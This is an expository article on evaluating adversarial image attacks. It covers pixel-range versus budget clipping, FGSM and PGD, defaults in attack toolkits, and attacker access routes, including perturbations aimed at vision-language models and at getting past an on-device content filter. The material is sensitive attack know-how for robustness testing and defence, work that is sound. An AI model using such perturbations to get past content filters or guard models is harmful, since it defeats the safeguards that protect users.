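# Should adversarial attacks on images be evaluated without pixel clipping?

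## Pixel values, perturbations and the two kinds of clipping

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a small, deliberately chosen change to an image that makes the classifier mislabel it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added an invisibly faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and the image-recognition network GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon. Researchers and developers run such attacks on their own models to measure how easily the models fail.

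An attack adds numbers to an image's pixel values, and the results can fall outside the range an image file can store, which runs from pure black to pure white. Most evaluations then replace each out-of-range value with the nearest value in the range. This is called clipping, and evaluators disagree about when to do it in a test.

### Images as lists of numbers

A greyscale image is a list of numbers, one brightness per pixel. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. The length of the list is d. Photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels, so d = 3,072. A 224-by-224 crop from ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, has d = 150,528.

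An ordinary image file spends 8 bits on each number, enough for the 256 whole values from 0 to 255. Software for neural networks usually divides these by 255. PyTorch's *ToTensor*, a conversion function in a widely used programming library, turns values from 0 to 255 into decimal numbers from 0.0 to 1.0. The pixel range is then 0 to 1, and the set of valid images is the box [0,1]^d, meaning every list of d numbers that all lie between 0 and 1. (Strictly, a file holds only multiples of 1/255, which most attacks ignore until a final rounding.)

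Many models shift and stretch the values once more before the first layer. The formula in PyTorch's *Normalize* subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation. The documentation of PyTorch's *resnet50*, a common ImageNet classifier, lists the constants, and the new limits follow from them:

| Channel | Mean | Standard deviation | 0 becomes | 1 becomes | A change of 8/255 becomes |
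|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.485 | 0.229 | −2.118 | 2.249 | 0.137 |
| Green | 0.456 | 0.224 | −2.036 | 2.429 | 0.140 |
| Blue | 0.406 | 0.225 | −1.804 | 2.640 | 0.139 |

After this normalisation, a value of −2 in the red channel is valid, and 0 and 1 are no longer the limits of the pixel range. An evaluator who clips at 0 and 1 forces every red value into the band from 124 to 182 on the 8-bit scale, which badly distorts the image. One way to avoid this is to treat normalisation as part of the model. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes a library of attacks and defences that does this. The user supplies the two constants to the classifier, and the attack works on ordinary pixel values.

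### Perturbations, budgets and norms

The perturbation δ is the list of d changes that an attack adds to an image x, so the model receives x + δ. The budget ε is the largest size of δ that the evaluation allows. The evaluator measures this size with a norm, which is a rule for expressing the size of a list as a single number.

Take a greyscale image of three pixels, x = (0.20, 0.50, 0.98), and suppose that an attack turns it into (0.23, 0.46, 0.98). The perturbation is δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0), and its size depends on the norm:

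- ℓ∞ is the largest single change, ignoring its sign: 0.04.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary straight-line distance: √(0.03² + 0.04² + 0²) = 0.05.
- ℓ1 is the sum of the changes, again ignoring signs: 0.03 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.07.

The three norms give similar sizes for a change to three pixels, but very different sizes for a change to a real image. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, about 0.031, gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.031, an ℓ2 size of 1.74 and an ℓ1 size of 96.4. An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each value separately and lets the attack alter all of them, whereas an ℓ1 budget favours larger changes to fewer values.

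Readers also need to know the pixel scale to interpret a budget ε. Goodfellow and colleagues quote ε = 0.007 for the panda, which corresponds to one step of 8-bit brightness after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same step is 0.004. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use ε = 8 (in steps out of 255) for CIFAR-10 and ε = 0.3 (as a fraction of the full range) for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They also point out that a budget of more than half the range makes no sense, because an attacker could turn any image uniformly grey and no classifier could then be right.

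### How an attack searches

The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method, starts from the loss L, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label y. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which tells for each of the d values whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. The attack keeps only the signs and moves every value by the whole budget in the harmful direction:

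x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why the fast gradient sign method is effective. If the image has d values and the weights have average magnitude m, the perturbation shifts the output by ε · m · d. The shift grows with the number of values, while the perturbation's ℓ∞ size stays at ε. At ε = 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image, the shift is about 96 times the average weight magnitude, although no value moves by more than about 3% of the range. For ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets, the toolbox of Nicolae and colleagues uses the gradient itself instead of its signs and rescales it to size ε.

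The formula does not keep x′ inside the pixel range. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that a range clip does this in practice.

A single large step is only as good as the assumption that the loss keeps rising in a straight line. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and looks again after each:

1. Start at x, or at a random point within the budget around x.
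2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move each value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. If the total change from x now exceeds the budget, go back to the nearest point within it. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y))). On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a network against seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8. Seven steps can carry a value 14 units away, so the projection has real work to do. The resulting network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The model and the budget are the same in the last three figures; only the search improved. The projection in their formula returns to the set of allowed perturbations, which they take to be the ℓ∞ ball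 around x, and the formula does not mention the pixel range. (Projecting onto both limits together takes more care in some norms than in others.)

The one-step attack and PGD are both fixed-budget attacks, in which the evaluator chooses ε and the attack searches for the greatest loss within that budget. A minimum-norm attack instead searches for the smallest δ that changes the label, and the size of that δ is the result. Carlini and Wagner (2016) set up their attack this way in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, and also require x + δ to lie in [0,1]^d so that it is "still a valid image". *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), which compares more than 100 attack implementations, places the same condition on both kinds of attack.

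One run of a minimum-norm attack gives results for every perturbation budget ε. If the smallest perturbation found for an image has size 0.02, the attack succeeds on that image at any budget of 0.02 or more. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue for reporting the whole curve of results across budgets because rankings at a single ε are unstable. When they moved ε away from the usual reference value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in the ranking under ℓ2. A minimum-norm attack searches without a fixed budget, so the pixel range is the only limit on the perturbations it can try.

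### Range clipping and budget clipping

Range clipping replaces every pixel value below 0 (black) with 0 and every value above 1 (white) with 1. Budget clipping cuts back any perturbation larger than ε, so that each pixel stays within ε of its original value.

The third pixel of the example is x = 0.98, and the ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, about 0.0314. If the attack follows the gradient and brightens the pixel by 2/255 in each of nine consecutive steps, the pixel ends at 1.0506 with no clipping.

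| Clipping in force | Values permitted | Where the pixel ends |
|---|---|---|
| None | any | 1.0506 |
| Budget clipping only | 0.9486 to 1.0114 | 1.0114 |
| Range clipping only | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0.9486 to 1 | 1 |

Without range clipping, the pixel stays within the budget but ends at 1.0114, or 257.9 on a scale that stops at 255. In the rest of the argument, an unclipped perturbation means one like this, which stays within the budget but is free to leave the pixel range. Without budget clipping, the upward move still stays within the budget, because range clipping stops it at white, only 0.02 away. If the gradient had pointed down, the same nine steps would have taken the pixel to 0.9094, a change of 18/255 or 2.25 times the budget, and range clipping would not have stopped it.

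With both kinds of clipping applied, the pixel brightens by 0.02, or 64% of what the budget allows. The same pixel could still darken by the full 8/255, and a mid-grey pixel at 0.5 could change by the full 8/255 in either direction. Range clipping never makes a change larger, because the original value was already valid. The realised perturbation, which is the difference between the original image and the one the model receives, may therefore be smaller than the perturbation the attack computed.

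Budget clipping depends on the norm. For ℓ∞, it clips each change separately, so a budget of 0.025 turns (0.03, −0.04, 0) into (0.025, −0.025, 0). For ℓ2, it scales all the changes by the same factor. The original changes have an ℓ2 norm of 0.05, so the same budget halves each one to give (0.015, −0.02, 0). Range clipping acts on each pixel value separately, whatever the norm.

The literature often uses one word for both operations. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, define an operator named Clip, which their text describes as keeping the image within ε of the original. The formula does more than that:

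Clip(X′) = min{255, X + ε, max{0, X − ε, X′}}

For a pixel at 250 with ε = 8, the budget sets the lower limit at 242 and the pixel range sets the upper limit at 255. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) repeat the formula with the same description in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, then remark that another attack, box-constrained L-BFGS, applies no pixel clipping. But the "box" in that attack's name is the pixel range. As Carlini and Wagner explain, its optimiser keeps every value between 0 and 1 during the search, so the result needs no clipping. Readers who see "without clipping" in a paper should check which limit, if any, the attack dropped.

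Some papers use clearer notation. Nicolae and colleagues define one function that takes the lowest and highest pixel values and another that takes a norm and ε. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) lists the two limits as separate conditions on x′.

### Scoring an attack

Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the attack makes the model misclassify. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, give the link between them:

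robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Clean accuracy here means accuracy on unaltered images, and the attack skips images the model already misclassifies. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under twenty-step PGD, so the attack succeeds on 47.5% of the images the model originally classified correctly. Cinà and colleagues instead divide by all test images and count the model's original errors as successes, which would give a success rate of 54.2%. Both conventions are in current use, so a success rate should be reported with its denominator.

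*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) explains that with the narrower denominator, two models' success rates may describe different sets of images, because the models get different images right. This problem doesn't arise when comparing clipped and unclipped attacks on one model, because the unaltered images and the model's answers to them are the same in both runs.

Robust accuracy, strictly defined, is the share of images for which no perturbation in the allowed set succeeds. A failed attack shows only that one search found no successful perturbation, not that none exists. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) explains. In the example above, this upper bound fell from 56.1% to 45.8%.

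The allowed set is where range clipping comes in. A fixed-budget evaluation asks for the δ that maximises the loss L(x + δ, y) subject to two conditions:

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0,1]^d

The question is whether evaluators should enforce the second condition, that x + δ be a valid image, when they score an attack. Removing it only adds candidate perturbations, so true robust accuracy can only fall or stay the same. In some software, evaluators can easily make this choice by accident. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes range clipping as an optional setting of the library's one-step attack.

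The network will not raise an error if a pixel value is out of range. ResNet-50's normalisation, for example, turns a red value of 1.0114 into 2.299, slightly above the valid limit of 2.249, and the network processes it as usual. An 8-bit file cannot store that value. An attack that needs it to succeed therefore tells us about the model as a mathematical function, and whether anyone could carry out the attack on a deployed system depends on where the attacker's values enter.

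## How attacks, toolkits and benchmarks have treated the pixel range

A published result such as "50% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255" does not specify whether the attack had to stay inside the pixel range. The paper that introduced adversarial examples for deep networks included this constraint. The formulas for several well-known attacks then omitted it, before later attacks included it again. For many results, whether the constraint was applied now depends on a default setting in the evaluators' software.

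### From an explicit constraint to none

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the closest image to x that a network would give a chosen wrong label l. With f for the classifier, their problem was:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l and x + δ ∈ [0,1]^d

The smallest perturbation that changes a neural network's label is impractical to compute exactly. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" instead minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss, and searched for a weight at which the label changed. It kept the condition that pixels stay in range, which its optimiser, box-constrained L-BFGS, enforced during the search.

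A year later Goodfellow and colleagues dropped the condition. Neither the formula for their one-step attack nor the text around it mentions range clipping. Their code may still have clipped, but their calculation for a linear model leaves clipping out. It gives an output shift of ε · m · d, which is the same for every image. With range clipping the shift would vary from image to image, because a pixel that is already black can't be darkened and so would add nothing to the shift.

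Goodfellow and colleagues call MNIST's handwritten digits "essentially binary", meaning that nearly every pixel is black or white. They attack these images with ε = 0.25, which moves a black pixel from 0 to 0.25 or −0.25 and a white one from 1 to 0.75 or 1.25. If the gradient's signs split evenly, roughly half of all values leave the range. The attack produced error rates of 99.9% on a shallow softmax classifier and 89.4% on a maxout network, but one cannot tell from the paper how much of that error would remain after clipping. For CIFAR-10 they use ε = 0.1 on preprocessed images whose values have a standard deviation of about 0.5. The paper does not list the values of black and white on that scale, so a reader would have to run the preprocessing code to find them.

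The omission fits their aim, which was to explain why networks fail. In an appendix, they feed classifiers pure random noise, drawing each of an image's 784 values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About two thirds of these values fall outside the range 0 to 1.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, left the range out of a minimum-norm attack. Their method replaces the classifier near the current image with a linear approximation. In the simplest case, with two classes, a formula then gives the shortest step to the boundary between them:

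δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

Here f(x) is the classifier's score, which changes sign at the boundary, and w is its gradient. The attack takes the step, makes a new approximation and repeats until the label changes. In practice the search often stops on the boundary, so the attack lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to cross it. The problem statement, algorithms and experiments do not limit x + δ to valid images.

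*DeepFool* ignored the pixel range, which matters more for some of its results than for others. The paper reports the average size of the perturbation δ divided by the size of the image, both in ℓ2. For GoogLeNet on ImageNet the ratio is 0.0019, so a typical pixel value leaves the range only if it was already very close to black or white. For LeNet, a small network, on MNIST the ratio is 0.2, and most MNIST pixels are already black, so values leave the range more easily. According to *SparseFool* (2018), most common ℓ2 and ℓ∞ algorithms also ignored the range.

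### The range comes back

Kurakin and colleagues applied their Clip operator, which enforces both the pixel range and the budget, after every step of their iterative attack. Their formula for the one-step attack in the same paper does not include Clip. They ran their attacks with budgets of up to 128 on the 0–255 scale, and at 128 a full step takes every pixel out of range in one of the two directions. The photographs they printed for their main experiment had no out-of-range values, because they saved the printouts as PNG files, which cannot store them. They do not state whether they clipped the one-step images to the pixel range when measuring accuracy on 50,000 ImageNet images.

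Later authors often shortened the Clip operator when they described this attack. Carlini and Wagner write the update as

x′ ← x′ − clip_ε(α · sign(∇L))

with no lower or upper pixel limit. (The minus sign is there because they aim at a chosen label.) *Feature Squeezing* (2017) has a similar formula and mentions only the budget. Read literally, both formulas clip the step instead of the image, which would not even hold the total change within the budget. Anyone who relied on these descriptions would conclude that the original attack ignored the pixel range.

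For their own attack, Carlini and Wagner compared three ways of keeping x + δ in the range during the search, and they counted a success only after rounding every value to a whole number from 0 to 255. The rounding mattered because their perturbations were so small. On ImageNet, they could change an image's predicted label by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

Other minimum-norm attacks also adopted the constraint that the image stay inside the box of valid pixel values. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, keep DeepFool's linear approximation of the decision boundary but look for the nearest point that is both on the approximate boundary and inside the box. If no such point exists, their attack moves toward the corner of the box closest to the boundary. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive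 Norm Constraints* (2021) also includes the box as a constraint.

Croce and Hein describe DeepFool as a method that steps to the boundary and then clips to [0,1]^d. The 2015 DeepFool paper doesn't include this clipping step, but some software versions of the attack do. "DeepFool" in a results table can therefore mean either procedure.

### The rule in AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks, including one by Croce and Hein, that many researchers use as a standard test. It takes a model whose inputs run from 0 to 1 and keeps every attacked image within that range. The limits are constants in the code, so a user cannot turn off clipping by forgetting a setting. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, scores its entries with AutoAttack on the same scale. A model that needs normalised inputs must normalise them as its first operation.

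If an evaluator normalises images before passing them to AutoAttack, the pixel limits are wrong because 0 and 1 no longer represent black and white. The perturbation budget is also wrong. With the ResNet-50 normalisation constants, a budget of 8/255 on the normalised scale allows a change of only about 1.8/255 in the red channel of the original image.

### What the toolkits do by default

CleverHans, an early library of attacks, clips by default in some attacks but not in others. Its *attacks module* lists the default lower and upper limits, clip_min and clip_max, as None (no limits) for the one-step attack, and as 0 and 1 for DeepFool, L-BFGS and the attack of Carlini and Wagner. A user who compares the one-step attack with Carlini and Wagner's at default settings is therefore comparing an attack that can leave the pixel range with one that cannot.

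The CleverHans source code for PGD also sets the pixel limits to None by default. The program checks that the original images lie within the limits and clips the attacked image after each step only if the user supplies them. Otherwise it runs to the end without a warning, and at the default budget of 0.3, a black MNIST pixel can finish at −0.3. The library's version of Kurakin and colleagues' iterative attack builds on this code, so by default it applies only the budget, even though the attack's published formula includes the pixel range. The same default has spread with copies of the code. IRT SystemX's *advertrain.dependencies.cleverhans package* documents a PyTorch version of the one-step attack in which both limits are None.

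CleverHans users have noticed the problem with at least one attack. In February 2023, someone opened a GitHub pull request to make the library raise an error when Carlini and Wagner's attack is run with a limit of None.

Published descriptions of an attack may not show whether it clipped pixels. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* recommends that researchers report the values of all configuration parameters, but its model sentence gives only the library version, the attack, an ε of 0.3 and the resulting accuracy. If a researcher followed that model, readers could not tell whether the attack had clipped.

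The AdverTorch library has the same one-step attack with the same default budget of 0.3, but its limits default to 0 and 1, so the black pixel stops at 0. Torchattacks requires input images with values from 0 to 1, according to its documentation.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, by Nicolae and colleagues, attaches the pixel limits to the classifier, so all attacks on it can share them. In version 1.0.0, the user supplied the limits as one pair, `clip_values`, when setting up the classifier. In the current *art.estimators* documentation, `clip_values` can also be `None`, in which case an attack has no limits to clip to.

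Foolbox, another widely used library, requires users to set a pair of limits, named bounds, when they prepare a model for attack. Users can still enter the wrong limits, such as −3 and 3 for normalised images. Foolbox also returns a "raw" and a "clipped" version of each attacked image, where "clipped" refers to the perturbation budget, not the pixel range.

| Toolkit | Where the limits go | If the user does nothing |
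|---|---|---|
| CleverHans: one-step attack, PGD | clip_min and clip_max, per attack | No range clipping |
| CleverHans: Carlini and Wagner, DeepFool, L-BFGS | clip_min and clip_max, per attack | Limits of 0 and 1 |
| AdverTorch: one-step attack | clip_min and clip_max, per attack | Limits of 0 and 1 |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | clip_values, on the classifier | No range clipping if clip_values is None |
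| Foolbox | bounds, on the model | The program asks for them |
| AutoAttack | Fixed in the code | Limits of 0 and 1 |

A single pair of limits cannot describe the pixel range of normalised colour images, because each channel has its own range. With the ResNet-50 constants, a pair wide enough for all three channels runs from −2.118 to 2.640, which allows red values as high as the equivalent of 278 on the 8-bit scale and blue values as low as −18. A narrower pair would exclude some valid colours.

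### A study that had to clip afterwards

Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, ran into this problem. They wanted to know how often an image that fools one network also fools another, and they attacked five ImageNet networks with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Foolbox. Two of the networks, VGG16 and VGG19, expect images on the 0–255 scale minus a different mean for each colour:

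| Channel | Mean | 0 becomes | 255 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 103.939 | −103.9 | 151.1 |
| Green | 116.779 | −116.8 | 138.2 |
| Red | 123.68 | −123.7 | 131.3 |

The attack functions accepted only one minimum and one maximum for all channels. Petrov and Hospedales therefore let the attacks run without the true limits and repaired the images afterwards:

1. They reversed the preprocessing to get back to ordinary pixel values.
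2. They clipped these values to the range from 0 to 255.
3. They clipped again, to within a chosen distance of the original image. The distances ran from 0 to 150 in steps of 5.
4. They rounded every value to the nearest whole number.

The one-step attack was run with ε = 100, so clipping the image only afterward should make no difference at distances up to 100. The attack computes its gradient once, at the original image, and the two clips reduce the oversized step to the one a smaller budget with range clipping would have produced.

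The iterative attack took 100 steps of size 1, and Petrov and Hospedales note that the toolbox's version did not clip after each step, although it had a setting for this. A VGG pixel that starts at 250 and keeps brightening reaches 255 after five steps and can keep rising for another 95. During those later steps, the attack computes its gradients at images that no 8-bit file can hold. The final clip brings the pixel back to 255 but does not change the gradients already used, so the result may be weaker than that of an attack that stayed within the range throughout.

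The paper also reports that, before the repair, each network's accuracy was about 2% or lower on images that all five networks had originally classified correctly with at least 98% confidence. These figures describe the networks as mathematical functions. The paper uses them to confirm that the attacks were strong on the network they targeted, and bases its transfer results on the repaired images.

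The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox now accepts arrays as limits, with a separate bound for each value, so the workaround should no longer be necessary, but support is uneven. In a GitHub discussion, a user traces a failure of the toolbox's Brendel-Bethge attack to array limits and suggests adding an error message to tell users to supply a single minimum and maximum. Making normalisation part of the model avoids this problem.

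### Where to look in a paper and its code

A reader who wants to know which convention a result follows can check these places in turn:

1. **The problem statement.** The condition x + δ ∈ [0,1]^d, or a phrase such as "valid image" or "box constraint", tells what the authors meant to enforce. A bare ‖δ‖ ≤ ε leaves the question open, since many authors write only the budget and clip to the range in code.
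2. **The definition of Clip or Π.** The formula enforces the pixel range only if it contains 0 and 1, or 0 and 255, as well as ε. For an older attack, the original paper is a safer guide than a later summary.
3. **The preprocessing.** If normalisation happens before the attack, the limits should differ by channel.
4. **The call to the toolkit.** The arguments to look for are clip_min, clip_max, clip_values and bounds. Where they are missing the default applies, so the library's version number matters too.
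5. **The attack loop, if the authors wrote their own.** PyTorch code usually clips with a function named clamp, NumPy code with one named clip. If the line with the pixel limits comes after the loop, the authors clipped afterwards.
6. **The line that computes accuracy.** A script may clip the images it saves or displays and still score the model on the unclipped ones.

If a paper has no released code, the reported size of its perturbations can help show whether the attack clipped pixels to the valid range. An unclipped one-step attack with ε = 0.3 changes nearly all 784 values of an MNIST image by 0.3, which gives an ℓ2 size of about 8.4. If range clipping blocks half of those changes, the size falls to about 5.9.

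In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues compared their attacks with random noise, which they added to MNIST images with a standard deviation of 0.1. They list the noise's average distortion as 0.1, but clipping would have reduced it to about 0.07, because nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black or white. Either they listed the intended size of the noise, or they kept their adversarial images within the pixel range but did not clip the noisy ones.

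## Deciding whether out-of-range values can reach the model

A pixel value of 1.05, slightly brighter than white, can harm a deployed system only if it is still 1.05 when it reaches the model. Many systems change it to 1 before then, so whether to clip in an evaluation depends first on what access the attacker has.

An attacker can know everything about a model and still have little access to it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe an attacker by goal, knowledge of the system and "action space", meaning the inputs the attacker can produce. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), the attacker has all the weights of a guard model, which screens images for unsafe content, but can only spread image files on public platforms and wait for users to submit them.

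*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of attacks on models whose internals the attacker cannot see, mentions a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware inside a secure enclave. The enclave is a protected part of the processor that hides the parameters, so the attacker cannot read the weights but can submit inputs without limit. Knowing whether an attack is "white-box", meaning that the attacker has full knowledge of the model, is therefore not enough to determine whether a value of 1.05 can reach the model.

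| Where the attacker's values enter | Does 1.05 survive? | What an unclipped success proves |
|---|---|---|
| An uploaded 8-bit file | No | Something about the model as a function |
| A camera | No | Something about the model as a function |
| A program that passes floating-point arrays | Yes, unless the program checks or clamps | A working attack for anyone who can call the program |
| The preprocessing pipeline | Yes, unless a later step clamps | A working attack by someone who could probably do worse |
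| Data with no natural 0-to-1 range | It depends on the source and the conversion | A working attack if the source can produce the value |

### Image files and cameras

A pixel value of 1.05 becomes 267.75 on the 8-bit scale, which stops at 255. Most software saves it as 255, but careless conversion code can wrap around and save 11, which is almost black. Either way, the model never receives the value that the attack computed, so the evaluator has to clip the image and test it again before drawing conclusions about attacks on systems that accept uploaded images.

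Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) give a good example of evidence for this route in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*. They attacked four vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and tried to change a model's confidence in its answer without changing the answer. Although they had the weights and used gradients, they kept every step within both the 8/255 budget and the pixel range. They saved the results as 8-bit images, and all 120,000 passed a check against both limits, although 6.1% were identical to the original image.

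The provider preprocesses images after they are uploaded. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) reports that two older commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, prepare images in very different ways, and that a provider's resizing can distort a perturbation designed for another pipeline.

Resizing can also create out-of-range values from a valid file. Bicubic resizing, a common method, computes each new pixel from its neighbours and gives some of them negative weights. In one version of the formula, a point halfway between two pixels gets the weights −0.094, 0.594, 0.594 and −0.094. If black is 0 and white is 1, then in a row of black, white, white, white, the value halfway between the first two white pixels is 0 + 0.594 + 0.594 − 0.094 = 1.094. If the pipeline uses floating-point numbers and never clamps the result, the model receives a value above 1 even though the attacker sent a valid file.

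For this route, the evaluator should therefore enforce the pixel range on the file, then run the real preprocessing without constraining its output. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) follows the preprocessing part of this principle by evaluating attacks with the original image processor of Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model. That processor blocks gradients, so the paper searches for attacks through a copy that lets them pass. The copy uses bilinear resizing, which has no negative weights and cannot overshoot.

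A camera has a similar ceiling. Once a sensor pixel has registered as much light as it can, more light gives the same top reading, and total darkness gives the lowest one, so nothing an attacker holds in front of the lens will produce a pixel value of 1.05. (Cameras that merge several exposures are an exception, covered below with high-dynamic-range data.) Some attackers use the ceiling. Gilmer and colleagues mention clear sprays for licence plates, which are meant to make the plate unreadable by overexposing any photograph of it. The resulting pixel values are all in range, but the change is far larger than any usual ε.

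If a model gets its images from a camera, an attack that succeeds on a clipped digital image is only weak evidence that the model can be fooled in practice. The attacker changes an object or its lighting, and the resulting pixels also depend on distance, angle, exposure and blur. An attack that succeeds without clipping is even weaker evidence, because no scene could make the camera produce its out-of-range pixel values.

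### Programs that accept floating-point arrays

Research scripts, some library functions and some internal services pass the model an array of numbers without an image file in between. A floating-point array can hold out-of-range values such as 1.05, and the usual conversion functions do not necessarily clip them. PyTorch's *ToTensor*, for example, leaves the values in a floating-point array unchanged.

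If a program accepts arrays directly, an attack that succeeds without clipping works for anyone who can call the program. Whether it's also a threat depends on whether the attacker deceives someone else. Someone who feeds out-of-range arrays to a private copy of a model does not. But suppose a phone runs a content filter in an enclave and the owner wants to get something past it. The owner controls the hardware, so the attack can work if the protected code accepts arrays, but not if it accepts only image files.

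A caller who fills in the array can send any image, which Gilmer and colleagues call "unconstrained input". Such an attacker has a reason to keep ε small only if someone compares the image with the original. A person would make that comparison on a screen, and an ordinary screen shows 1.05 as white. An attack that is both small and out of range therefore needs a specific setting, where the program takes raw arrays but something still stops the attacker from sending a completely different picture.

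### An attacker inside the preprocessing pipeline

An attacker inside the pipeline can change the tensor (the array that the model receives) after the system has resized and normalised the image. With ResNet-50's normalisation constants, a red pixel value of 1.05 becomes 2.467, above the valid limit of 2.249. This value reaches the model unless a later step clamps the tensor. It matters which scale the evaluator means, because 1.05 on the normalised scale is an ordinary red of 0.725.

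*Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (2025) describes a defence, but it shows what a party in this position can do. The defence adds a learned tensor to the preprocessed image to strengthen a vision-language model's safety behaviour. Because preprocessing brings every image to a fixed size, one tensor works for images of any resolution. The operator can add the tensor because they run the pipeline. An attacker would need the same control over the pipeline, perhaps through a compromised software package.

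Someone with that much control could usually swap the whole image or rewrite the model's answer. Gilmer and colleagues argue more generally that if an attacker can reach the goal more easily without causing a labelling error, the adversarial-example game may be missing what matters for that system's security. An unclipped attack that succeeded in this setting would be real, but the operator would do better to secure the pipeline than to retrain the model.

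Attackers can also exploit preprocessing just by submitting images. *Counterfeit Answers* (2025), a paper on attacks against systems that answer questions about documents, describes earlier work on image-scaling attacks, in which a change to an image becomes adversarial only after the system resizes it. *Steal the Patch Size* designs perturbations that work under one provider's preprocessing and fail under another's. Both attacks require knowing the preprocessing pipeline. The attacker still sends ordinary images, so the pixel values must stay within the limits of the file format.

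### Data with no natural range from 0 to 1

High-dynamic-range images store brightness as floating-point numbers, and a lamp can be hundreds of times brighter than the wall behind it. If 1 is the brightness of a sheet of white paper, 1.05 is a normal value. Clipping at 1 would remove information from the original image as well as from the attack.

A CT scan measures how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays, on a scale where air is −1000 and water is 0. Software often selects a window of this scale before passing the scan to a model. A common window for soft tissue runs from −160 to 240, which the software maps to 0 and 1. A pixel value of 1.05 then corresponds to a reading of 260, which real bone can produce. That value reaches the model if the software only rescales the readings, but not if it also clips those outside the window.

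Audio also has a limited range, which software usually sets at −1 to 1, so −0.5 is valid and 1.05 is not. An attacker who can pass floating-point samples to the model can still send 1.05. But an attacker who plays a sound near a voice assistant, another case that Gilmer and colleagues discuss, has to go through a microphone, which saturates much as a camera does.

It is harder to decide which values can reach the model when the input is a feature vector. A malware detector may reduce a program to a list of numbers, for example a 1 for each system function the program uses and a 0 for each one it doesn't. Values of 1.05 and 0.5 are both impossible here, but range clipping would let 0.5 through. The attacker edits the program, not the vector, and Gilmer and colleagues point out that the edited program still has to work as malware. The right condition is therefore that some working program produces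 the vector, which a minimum and maximum for each number can't guarantee.

In all these cases, the evaluator should replace [0,1]^d with the set of inputs that the source can produce. Depending on the data, this set may be wider or much narrower than [0,1]^d.

### A clamp at the model's input

If out-of-range values can arrive, the defender can simply clip every input to the valid range just before it enters the model. This operation is often called a clamp. If C is the clamp and f is the original model, the protected model computes f(C(z)) for any input z.

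Suppose an unclipped perturbation δ fools the protected model on a valid image x. The original model then sees C(x + δ), which is a valid image. Its difference from x is

δ′ = C(x + δ) − x

Range clipping never enlarges a change, so δ′ stays within the same ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ budget and would have fooled the original model as an ordinary clipped attack. Conversely, the clamp does not alter a perturbation that already keeps the image in range. The protected model's true robust accuracy without a range condition therefore equals the original model's with one.

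The clamp needs no retraining and leaves valid images unaltered. If overshoot from bicubic resizing used to reach the model, the clamp will now remove it, so the defender should measure accuracy on clean images again. The clamp doesn't protect against clipped attacks, which are the ones most attackers can carry out.

A defender can rely on the clamp under three conditions:

1. It comes after the last point at which the attacker can change the values. A clamp in the upload code does nothing against someone who alters the normalised tensor later.
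2. Its limits match the scale at that point, which after normalisation means a separate pair for each colour channel.
3. It runs in code that the attacker cannot edit. On a company's server this is normally true. In the enclave example, the clamp has to be inside the enclave.

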